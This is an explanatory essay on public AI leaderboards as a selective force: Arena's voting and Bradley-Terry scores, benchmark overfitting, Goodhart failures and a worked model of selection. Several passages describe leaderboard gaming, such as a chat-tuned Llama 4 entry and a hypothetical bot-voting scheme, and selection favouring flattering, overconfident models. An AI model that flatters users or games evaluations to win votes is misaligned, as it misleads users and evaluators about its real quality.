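# Leaderboards, benchmarks and user preference as fitness functions for AI models

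## How public AI rankings work and what it means to call them a fitness function

Public AI rankings order models by their results on a shared test. They mainly cover the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers quote these rankings when they launch a model, journalists use them to say which company is ahead, and buyers consult them before choosing a supplier. Some rankings are based on exams with fixed questions. The best-known ranking, Arena, is based on votes from members of the public, who compare two answers and choose the better one.

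The phrase "fitness function" comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program scores a population of candidate solutions to a problem, discards the weak ones, copies the strong ones with small changes, and repeats. The fitness function is the score that decides which candidates get copied. Calling public rankings a fitness function for AI means claiming that models and methods that score well attract money, users and imitators, so the next generation of models resembles the high scorers in whatever made them score highly. Those shared traits may not make the models better, because a high score can have causes other than quality.

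### Exams and votes

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The tasks might be multiple-choice questions in law, where a script compares the model's letter with the key, or programming problems, where the model's code has to pass a set of tests. Machine learning has relied on such benchmarks for decades. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Arena, traces their use from shared tasks in machine translation, through the image-recognition set ImageNet, to the language tests of the late 2010s. Developers still report benchmark results when they launch models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz counted at least nine benchmarks in its charts, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. They included tests of scientific work, computer-aided design and coding, and one test marked as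 internal.

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a test made of fixed questions, and the questions stay the same as models change. But the questions and answers can leak into training data, and the test stops separating good models from bad ones once every leading model gets nearly everything right. Singh and colleagues attribute Arena's rise largely to a third problem, which is that academic exams had stopped resembling what people used the models for, whereas visitors to a voting site bring new questions every day.

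Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and developed within LMSYS, a research organisation. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and was renamed Arena in January 2026, a change that AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* attributes to its expansion beyond language models. On 11 April 2026, its main ranking, for text conversations, was based on 5,781,909 votes across 339 models, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). By 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. In mid-2026, the company claimed more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its rankings, including those for images, video and web development. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) gave only "more than 10 million" comparisons at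 about the same date, so the larger total is best treated as the company's own claim.

### One battle

Suppose a visitor to an AI ranking site asks for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site selects two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Nobody tells the visitor what "better" means or checks whether the letter gets tenancy law right.

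According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. A visitor who chooses two named models to compare contributes only research data. After every vote, the site selects a new pair of models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

Arena then cleans the raw votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters for answers that reveal which model wrote them and for voters with statistically odd habits. It also reports that since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and that it has counted those votes since 12 May. These chats have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena says it had to correct two biases in the new votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.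 Some of the growth in the vote count since April therefore comes from these converted chats.

### From votes to a score

The obvious way to rank the models would be to count how often each one wins. It fails as soon as opponents differ in strength, since a mediocre model that mostly meets weak ones will look better than a good model that mostly meets strong ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength score per competitor. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

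P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A model twice as strong as its opponent wins two out of three battles. The computer looks for the strengths that make the full set of observed votes most probable. A tie usually counts as half a win for each model.

The method can place two models on the same scale even if they were never compared directly, such as a chatbot from 2023 and one from late 2026. If model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats model C in 60 of 100, the ratio of fitted strengths is 1.5 to 1 at each step. A is therefore 2.25 times as strong as C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in about 69% of battles.

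Strengths that multiply are awkward to read, so Arena rescales them to look like chess ratings:

Rᵢ = 400 × log₁₀ πᵢ + c,

where c is an arbitrary constant that moves every model up or down together. Only differences carry information, and the win rate that follows from a difference is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

Put in a gap of 20 points. Ten to the power 20/400 is about 1.122, and 1.122 divided by 2.122 is 0.529. The higher model should win about 53 battles in 100. A gap of 100 points means 64 in 100, and it takes 400 points to reach 91. These are smaller advantages than the ranks suggest. In the table of late November 2026, 20 points separated first place from fifth, and a visitor who met those two models once would have had to be quite attentive to tell which was which. (The published figures need one qualification: Arena adds further terms to the equation, among them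 a correction for the length and formatting of answers, so the win rate is the one to expect with those other things equal.)

The scale registers large changes. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from the battles of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, which is a gain of about 220 points in fifteen months.

Until December 2023 the site used an online version of Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that switching to Bradley–Terry gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. However, the new method assumes that each model's strength is fixed. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that a score fitted to all the data at once will settle on the true strength if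 one exists but, unlike an online score, will not adapt if the distribution of the data changes. That would be a serious defect in rating chess players, whose form rises and falls, but a language model with frozen weights is more likely to have a fixed strength.

### What the score takes for granted

The fitted scores are reliable only if the battles behind them meet a few conditions. One is unbiased sampling, which means that whether a battle takes place and is recorded must not depend on which model was likely to win. Showing some models more often than others is fairly harmless by itself. If each model had the same strength on every question, showing one of them ten times as often would only make its score more precise. But the scores can be biased when a model's strength varies by question and different models have faced different questions.

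Another condition is transitivity. If A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C by the margin the formula predicts. Models with specialities can break this condition. A might beat B on humour, B might beat C on code, and C might beat A on medical questions. One score per model can't represent all these results, so the fitted scores are an average over the mix of questions visitors asked.

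The comparisons must also link all the models, because a group that only played among itself couldn't be rated relative to the rest. Strictly, for any split of the models into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. The leader of November 2026 has probably never faced a chatbot from early 2023, so the gap between their ratings depends on chains of battles through the generations between them.

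Singh and colleagues argue that retiring models makes these conditions less likely to hold. They audited 243 public models and found that 205 had silently stopped receiving battles, while the official list of retired models had 47. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the questions and against the opponents of its time. Some of the researchers disclose that they had submitted their own models to Arena, which gave them an interest in the matter, but the statistical point holds regardless.

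Voters themselves may also change over time. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged about 17% over the whole period. But in 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters became harder to please, but Bradley–Terry mainly uses their judgments of which answer is better, so their rising standards seem to do its rankings little damage, at least over that period.

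### Reading a close table

Every Arena score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in which votes came in. In LMArena's example of how to run its ranking code, the intervals are set at 95%: if one could rerun the whole collection of votes many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the strength that the method is trying to estimate. The top of the text ranking for 23–29 November 2026, as the Chinese technology site published it in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena tables, looked like this:

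| Position | Model | Developer | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 | 1517–1537 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 | 1515–1525 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 | 1504–1520 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 | 1506–1518 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 | 1501–1513 | 18,959 |

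Arena turns these intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. By this rule, any of the top four models could be the true leader, because none of their intervals lies wholly below another's. Claude Opus 5.5 can rank third at best, because its interval ends at 1513, below the lower ends of Carbon's (1517) and Argon's (1515).

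The rule is conservative. Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is about 12 points (the square root of 10² + 6²), so a direct test would probably separate the two models even though their intervals touch. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon is harder to confirm because it implies a win rate of only 51%. Distinguishing that from an even split at the usual standard takes roughly 9,500 decisive battles between those two models. A 20-point gap would take about 1,200.

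More votes narrow the range. Gemini 4 Argon scored 1525 ± 9 on 4,892 votes in the October table of IT之家 (2026); six weeks and 24,000 votes later, it scored 1520 ± 5. But more votes reduce only random error. If visitors prefer whatever appears on the left, or whatever sounds confident, a million more votes will narrow the range without removing the effect of that preference from the score.

### Variation, selection, inheritance

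An evolutionary process needs candidates that differ, something that favours some over others, and a way for the favoured ones to pass on their features. All three have counterparts in AI.

Variation is plentiful. The text ranking lists 427 models from companies, universities and volunteers, and these are only the ones the public can see by name. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests in addition to about 400 public models. Developers test unreleased versions on the site under codenames and don't have to publish every result.

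Selection happens whenever someone uses a score to make a decision. A business adopts the model near the top of the table, an investor backs the laboratory that built it, or a developer with several finished versions releases the one that voters preferred. Singh and colleagues say that benchmarks in general heavily influence research directions and funding. LMArena tells visitors that their votes have already changed how models are trained and which ones get released. It sells evaluations, so it has reason to say this, but its claim is specific about the mechanism.

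Inheritance is easiest to see in the names on the leaderboard. "Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B" is Nvidia's further training of a model whose weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, Meta had published. In December 2023 LMSYS singled out OpenChat, OpenHermes-2.5 and Starling-7B as promising newcomers, and different groups had built all three on the same small model from the French company Mistral. Other names include a training method. The "DPO" in "Tulu 2 DPO 70B" stands for direct preference optimization, a published method of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Some models are also trained on other models' output. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early entries, are versions of Meta's first LLaMA model trained further on text that OpenAI's models had produced. A successful model's traits can pass to other models in any of these ways, including traits that nobody set out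 to copy.

### The Price equation

The American theorist George Price published in 1970 an equation that keeps the accounts of any such process, whether the things being copied are genes, firms or chatbots. Let z be some measurable trait, and let w be the number of copies or descendants that each member of the population leaves. Then the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

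Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

A bar and E both mark an average over the parents, Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its descendants. The average trait value can change because members with more of the trait leave more descendants (the first term) or because descendants differ from their parents (the second term).

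If three models give answers averaging 200, 300 and 400 words, and developers base one new model on the first, two on the second and three on the third, the originals average 300 words and 2 descendants each. The covariance between length and number of descendants is 66.7, and dividing it by the average number of descendants gives 33.3. If the descendants copied their parents exactly, the average answer would grow from 300 to about 333 words. If every developer instead trims the inherited length by 20 words, the second term is −20 and the average is about 313. Answers still get longer, although each developer has made its model more concise than the one it copied.

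The calculation does not depend on why the long-winded models left more descendants. Voters may like length, or they may like accuracy and the accurate models happened to be wordy.

The equation also exposes an ambiguity in the word "fitness". Price, like biologists generally, uses it to mean the number of descendants that actually appear. In evolutionary computation, it means the score a program uses to decide which candidates will reproduce. The programmer makes the number of descendants depend on that score, but nobody has done this in the AI industry. An Arena score is therefore a fitness function only to the extent that w, the number of descendants, rises with it. A leaderboard would exert no selection if people read it but didn't act on it.

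### When the measure becomes the target

The usual worry about selecting on a score is that it stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose an exam score reflects both understanding of a subject and familiarity with the style of that exam. While nobody trains for the exam, candidates differ little in familiarity, so the score tracks understanding. Once a high score is worth money, familiarity may become the easiest way to gain points, and differences in score begin to show who prepared hardest.

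Overfitting is a narrower idea than Goodhart's law, which concerns the measure itself. A model is overfitted when its gains on a test, or on one kind of test, do not carry over to new tasks. A whole field can overfit if everybody trains towards the same tests. A rising score alone is not evidence of either problem, because training for a good test can also improve the ability it is meant to measure. The only way to find out whether it has is to set new questions and see how much of the gain remains.

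### Where the analogy is loose

Natural selection works on variations that arise without regard to their usefulness. AI developers, by contrast, know what the tests look like, can predict fairly well what will raise a score, and design their changes accordingly. They can also pursue other goals without waiting for selection to eliminate models that lack the desired trait. When he announced GPT-6.2, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that making the models nicer to work with would take priority in upcoming releases.

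A new model can also descend from more sources than an organism, which has one or two parents. It may take its architecture from one rival, its training method from a university and part of its data from a third party's chatbot. The population is small, a few dozen serious developers, so the private judgment of a handful of people can outweigh any statistical tendency. Models are also judged by several scores, which rank them differently. In the last week of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Arena's text ranking but fourth on its web development ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth on text and first on web development, though at different effort settings. Arena also revises its rules several times a year.

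Foresight is the most serious of these differences, and it complicates the case for calling rankings a fitness function rather than simply weakening it. A developer who trains towards a leaderboard before release changes the model even if no rival fails. In Price's equation, this effect appears in the second term, as a difference between parent and descendant, rather than in the first, where one would have looked for it. Counting which models thrive and which disappear would miss it.

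## The case that competition on shared measures produces real progress

Defenders of public rankings argue that competition for a public score has driven much of the progress in machine learning, and that without such scores the field would choose its methods by reputation and advertising. They can argue this and still accept that rankings affect what developers build.

### The common task method

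In a "common task", an organiser publishes a dataset, sets a problem and a scoring formula, lets anyone enter, and posts the results in a public table. The format developed in the mid-1980s in language processing and biometrics. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then funded contests in speech and face recognition, among other fields, and sometimes gave the winners further grants, which was selection in a fairly literal sense. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for such funding decisions into the dominant way of judging machine-learning models.

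*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) credits the speed of recent AI research to contests on shared measures, combined with shared data and shared code that anyone can run. A contest reduces a piece of research to one number that other people can reproduce. A researcher who hears of a new top score can download the winning code, rerun it within minutes, change something and submit the result. If the change helps, everyone else starts from the improved version. Under the older practice, readers had to reconstruct an experiment from a published article that left out steps, and they often came to distrust other groups' results altogether.

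His longest-running example is CASP, a contest held roughly every two years since 1994 to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. Predictions improved gradually for years, then jumped when machine-learning researchers joined. Work on this problem led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* counts as the first for benchmark-driven research.

Donoho compares fields and decades, but other things changed too. He estimates that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived. It would count against his thesis if fields with all three habits advanced no faster than fields with two of them and similar computing power.

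Donoho's argument also depends on competitors sharing their code. Entrants in Netflix's million-dollar contest for film recommendations did not share code widely. In a contest like that, Donoho argues, other researchers learn who won but not how, and the winner may only have had a lucky set of tweaks. His argument is therefore less reassuring about today's leaderboards. Google and Anthropic held four of the top five places on Arena's text ranking in late November 2026, and neither publishes the code and data it uses to train those models.

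In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition challenge, and investment and talent poured into its underlying technology. Donoho thinks a quite different design could have produced the same jump in accuracy and, if someone had entered it that year, could have led to its own line of successors. If so, a contest can produce real progress even when chance partly determines which line of designs gets developed.

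### Rankings that hold when scores do not

For years, machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and tuned models against them, which statisticians would not have recommended. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense once information from it has reached the person building the model.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt tries to explain why benchmarks worked despite their flaws. In an essay on the book, of the same title, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts all the critics' complaints he lists, including narrow research goals, gaming and an advantage for large companies. He still writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

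His answer is that people should have been looking at the order of the models rather than their accuracy figures. A model's accuracy often drops sharply from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models is much more stable. Suppose three methods score 70%, 75% and 80% on one set of pictures, and 52%, 58% and 61% on a harder set. The third method is still the best choice on the harder set, even though its accuracy is well below 80%. A researcher deciding which method to copy mainly needs to know the order.

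Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this claim in *ImageNot* by building a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage, using noisy web data. They then took the main network designs that researchers had developed for ImageNet and trained them from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the size of each improvement over earlier designs was also similar. Salaudeen and Hardt contrast this with absolute accuracy, which typically falls sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

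This experiment compared designs, each trained from scratch, rather than finished models. That suits the evolutionary reading, because a successor usually inherits a design and trains it again. But every design was trained on the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own, and some include a lot of material resembling the popular tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, since the developer need not have used any of the actual test questions. It can still rank a weaker model above a stronger one that had less practice on similar material.

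Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether benchmarks rank models more consistently when every model has had the same preparation. They ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings two at a time using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material for each benchmark before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, equivalent to the same order for about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

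So Hardt's claim is considerably weaker for language models as released than it was for image classifiers. Even benchmarks on the same subject ranked models differently, with a τ of only 0.55 between the two mathematics tests. The claim still holds for a model's potential, meaning how good it becomes after equal preparation. That is more useful to a developer choosing a model to build on than to someone who wants to use a chatbot as it comes. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If the biggest models still ranked differently from test to test after equal preparation, the revised claim would fail as well.

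Tables that merge many tests into one ranking have a further weakness. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, adding weak models to some popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

### Why a reused test lasts longer than it should

Hardt's argument doesn't explain why the competitors' models didn't just fit the accidents of one particular test. Thousands of competitors saw their scores on the same questions, adjusted their models and tried again, which should have produced that result.

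Take a test with n questions and k models that somebody chose before seeing any results. By luck, some models will score above their true accuracy. The largest such error is of the order of

√(log k / n),

which grows very slowly with k. For 5,000 models and the 50,000 images of the ImageNet test, it comes to about 1.3 percentage points, ignoring constants. If each competitor can use earlier scores to design the next entry, the worst case is instead of the order of

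√(k / n),

or about 32 points for the same numbers.

A simple trick shows where the second formula comes from. Suppose the test consists of 50,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 5,000 sets of coin flips. Roughly half will score slightly above 50% and half slightly below. The competitor reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets and takes a majority vote of all 5,000 sets on each question. The combined entry will score about 60% on this test but 50% on any other, because the competitor has only used the scores to find out which coin flips happened to match this answer key.

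Real competitors seem to overfit to shared test sets far less than they could in theory. Replication studies, including *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, have found little sign of such overfitting in image recognition and data-science contests. Theorists have proposed several explanations.

Reusing a test set does less harm when the competing models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 ImageNet models and counted how often any two were both right or both wrong about the same image. This would have happened 62% of the time if the models had made their mistakes independently, but the actual figure was 85%. When a test set happens to contain too many images that are easy for one model, it also contains too many that are easy for the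 others, so trying another model adds little chance of a high score by luck.

Mania and colleagues used this similarity to calculate a guarantee. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity, allows 257,397 models with a true accuracy of 75.6% to take the ImageNet test with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Both figures apply to models chosen in advance. If competitors use their scores to build new models, the calculation has to cover every model they might have built after every possible series of scores, which makes a guarantee much harder to obtain. The researchers also note that similar models can still show progress, since two models that agree on 85% of images can differ by 15 points in accuracy.

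A benchmark is also harder to overfit when its questions have more possible answers. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never among a thousand categories, so each score reveals less about the answer key when there are more categories. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of attempts needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They then deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, starting from a good model and using its two most likely labels for each image to narrow the guessing. Their best attack gained about 3 points after 5,000 attempts. A researcher trying to build a better classifier would be unlikely to do this by accident.

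Competitors' habits may account for some of the rest. Mania and colleagues cite work showing that the danger is smaller when people react only to improvements on the previous best score, or when they can't use scores from long ago. The first condition is the idea behind the Ladder, a rule for running leaderboards.

All of these explanations assume that the competitor learns about the test only through its scores. They don't apply if the questions and answers are in the training data, because a model can then get an inflated score on its first attempt. They also cover only new questions drawn from the same source, and a model can do well on those while failing at the job the test was meant to represent. Within these limits, the theory is easy to test by writing new questions in the same way as the old ones and checking whether the most heavily tuned models' scores drop the most.

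### Arena's argument

Arena's managers can claim to avoid the problem of reuse, because visitors keep bringing new questions whose answers developers can't memorise in advance. The votes also measure whether people like a model's answers, which an exam doesn't. When LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, argued that measuring a model's usefulness requires giving it to real users.

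LMArena's fullest defence is *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to Singh and colleagues, whose study objected to large developers privately testing many unreleased variants under aliases and publishing only the best. LMArena disputes the size of the resulting distortion, but it also defends the practice on the grounds that helping developers find their best model is good for them and for users. It offers pre-release testing to any developer, as far as capacity allows.

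Testing several versions of a model and releasing the highest scorer can produce real progress as well as the inflated scores that critics call a "leaderboard illusion". Suppose a developer has five versions whose true Arena strengths vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test measures each with an error that has the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring version will appear about 16 points better than the average of the five. Roughly half of that lead is luck, which further votes will remove. The other half is real and benefits everyone who uses the released model, provided that voters prefer better models.

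LMArena says that any non-trivial rise in a score has to come from substantial improvements to the model. If improvement means that voters prefer the model's answers, this is nearly true by definition once enough new votes are in. Whether a higher score also means that the model serves users better depends on what people can judge during a short chat. A visitor who wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler can tell which draft reads better, but may not find out which one gets the law right until the landlord replies. The argument would fail if people often wished, after using the answers, that they had voted the other way.

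Prompts with new wording can still ask the same kinds of question. If most Arena visitors ask for similar things, a developer can prepare a model for the typical request without knowing the exact prompt. That preparation may also improve the model in ordinary use, or it may help only on Arena.

It is also unclear whose preferences a single ranking represents. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares rankings fitted separately for different languages and tasks with rankings fitted to random groups of votes, and finds that one model tends to beat another much more decisively within a language and task. Two models that rank almost equally overall may therefore differ widely for Turkish speakers asking technical questions, and a developer who follows the overall score has little reason to notice.

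### Compared with what?

Without public rankings, developers would still claim that their models were the best, and they would choose the tests, the prompts and which results to publish. Outsiders would find these claims hard to challenge. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the developers of most language models publish no figures on how much their training data overlap with the test questions, and nobody outside the company can measure the overlap without access to those data.

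A shared measure takes some of these choices away from the developer. On Arena, neither company picks the prompt or knows who will vote. With a static benchmark, anyone with access to the model can at least rerun the questions. But the charts in a launch announcement are only a partial check, because the developer has usually run the tests itself and decided which ones to show.

Arena has commercial interests too. LMArena reported that its evaluation business had passed an annualised rate of $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after launch, and it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Earning money from companies whose models it ranks raises questions about its independence, even if the rankings are honest. Still, Arena lets the public vote and publishes much of its method, which makes it more open than advertising.

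This argument's weakness is that it compares public rankings with the worst available alternative. A hospital or a law firm can try several models on its own work, and a government or a group of buyers can pay for independent tests. Public rankings are preferable to those options only if they help people choose well at a lower cost. A study could test whether rankings help by giving them to some buyers, giving others only the developers' announcements, and comparing how the chosen models perform on the buyers' own tasks.

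## The case that rankings breed whatever raises the score

Critics of public rankings worry mostly about their effect on future models. A ranking can help a hospital choose between this year's chatbots and still push next year's in a bad direction. If developers keep the variants that score highest, every trait that goes with a high score becomes more common, whether or not it is related to quality. This can happen even if no developer cheats or knows which traits are spreading.

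### The best of ten

Suppose a developer has ten finished variants of a chatbot, tests them all on a voting site and publishes the winner. Each variant's score is

S = Q + 0.5F + e,

where Q is quality, F is flattery or polish, and e is luck in which votes came in. Quality and polish each have a variance of 1 across the variants, and luck has a variance of 0.75. Voters give a point of polish half the weight of a point of quality. The calculation assumes that Q, F and e are independent of one another, that each follows a normal distribution, and that the ten variants are independent draws. All figures are differences from the average variant.

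Independent variances add up once the weights have been squared, so the variance of S is 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2, and its standard deviation is about 1.414. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected lead is therefore 1.54 × 1.414, or about 2.18 points. What that lead consists of depends on how each trait varies with the score:

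expected rise in a trait = 2.18 × Cov(trait, S) / Var(S).

The covariances with S are 1 for quality, 0.5 for polish and 0.75 for luck. Dividing each by 2 and multiplying by 2.18 gives a rise of 1.09 in quality, 0.54 in polish and 0.82 in luck. (The covariance plays the same part here as in the first term of the Price equation, with publication as the only way to reproduce.)

Now let the variants be closer in quality, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. The variance of S falls to 1.25, the winner's lead to 1.72 points, and the same voters with the same tastes produce a different winner:

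| | Quality varies widely | Variants close in quality | Close in quality, no luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead in score | 2.18 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Rise in quality | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Rise in polish | 0.54 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Rise in luck | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0 |

Quality rises less in the middle column partly because it varies less there. Polish rises more because it accounts for more of the difference between high and low scores. The same applies to rival companies whose models have become about equally good.

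The last column shows the result if the site collects enough votes to eliminate luck. The winner is better than before, and also considerably more polished. Luck was the least worrying part of the score because a new round of votes would have removed it, whereas users will encounter the winner's flattery every day.

A trait can spread even if voters never notice it. Suppose overconfidence correlates with polish at 0.6 and not at all with quality. In the first column, picking the winner would raise overconfidence by about a third of a standard deviation. Breeders call this a correlated response.

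Defenders of rankings can point out that quality rises in every column. Selection would lower quality only if there were a steep trade-off between quality and polish. If the correlation between them is −r, quality falls only when its standard deviation is less than r/2 times that of polish. In the middle column, where the standard deviations of quality and polish are 0.5 and 1, even a perfect trade-off would only stop quality from rising. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.2, any correlation more negative than −0.4 would make the winner worse than the average variant. Critics therefore need evidence of a trade-off to argue that rankings make models worse. The covariance is enough to support the claim that rankings make models more flattering than anyone intended.

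The harm from selecting on a score also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that a few are enormous, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The leader would then probably be worse than the models just below it. Such extreme errors are unlikely among ten variants that one team built from the same base model, but they might occur on a public leaderboard that mixes ordinary models with a few built to please voters.

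### Four ways for a good measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The worked example shows regressional failure, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, compares it to drafting basketball players by height alone. On a leaderboard, the variant that wins a private test of ten will usually score lower when the public votes on it again. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to overcome, because a statistician who knows the typical size of the error can discount high scores. That gives a more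 accurate estimate of how good the winner is, but if all ten scores shrink by the same proportion, the same variant still comes first.

In extremal failure, selection reaches a range where the measure stops tracking the goal. For example, a wind gauge can be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm beyond its design limit. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes something similar on Arena in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* Anyone could see that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but when he asked the site about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, he got two long, competent answers with different emphases and didn't know which was better. If voters can no longer judge the content, polish may decide the vote. How soon that happens depends on the task. Visitors can check whether a web page works without being able to write one, and they can ask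 about subjects they know well.

Causal failure happens when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training models against an imperfect automatic judge, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but selecting for length may produce longer answers that are no better. A developer makes the same mistake if it notices that the top models on Arena give long answers and trains its own model to do so. To avoid this, the developer could first pad some answers without adding information and test whether careful readers find them more useful. Even if they don't, the developer has a commercial reason to keep the padding if it wins votes on Arena.

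Adversarial failure involves people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which some people collected by breeding cobras. Meta's Llama 4 is a leaderboard example. In 2025 the company entered a variant tuned for chat, which wrote very long answers full of emojis and took second place. Goedecke reports that the entry fell to 32nd when the released model replaced it. He also describes a cruder method, though he accuses nobody of using it. Arena gets its answers from the developers' own servers, so a developer could recognise its model's text and direct automated accounts to vote for it. He thinks Arena could not detect the text matching, although its filters for voters with odd habits might catch the accounts.

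### Bad science without bad scientists

Research on science itself offers a worked-out model of such selection continuing for many generations. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Each has a power W, the chance that it confirms a hypothesis that is true, and an effort e, between 1 and 100, that it puts into rigour. The chance that it wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is

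α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

so more effort means fewer false positives. Effort also takes time. At each step of the simulation, a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones.

Take two labs with the same power, 0.8. A careful lab, with an effort of 75, wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses. It publishes about 8 new findings in 100 steps, and 36% of them are false. A hastier lab, with an effort of 15, wrongly confirms 20%. It publishes about 20 findings in the same time, and 69% of them are false. Anyone who counts papers will prefer the hasty lab. (It even makes slightly more true discoveries, because it runs more studies, but a reader can't tell which ones they are.)

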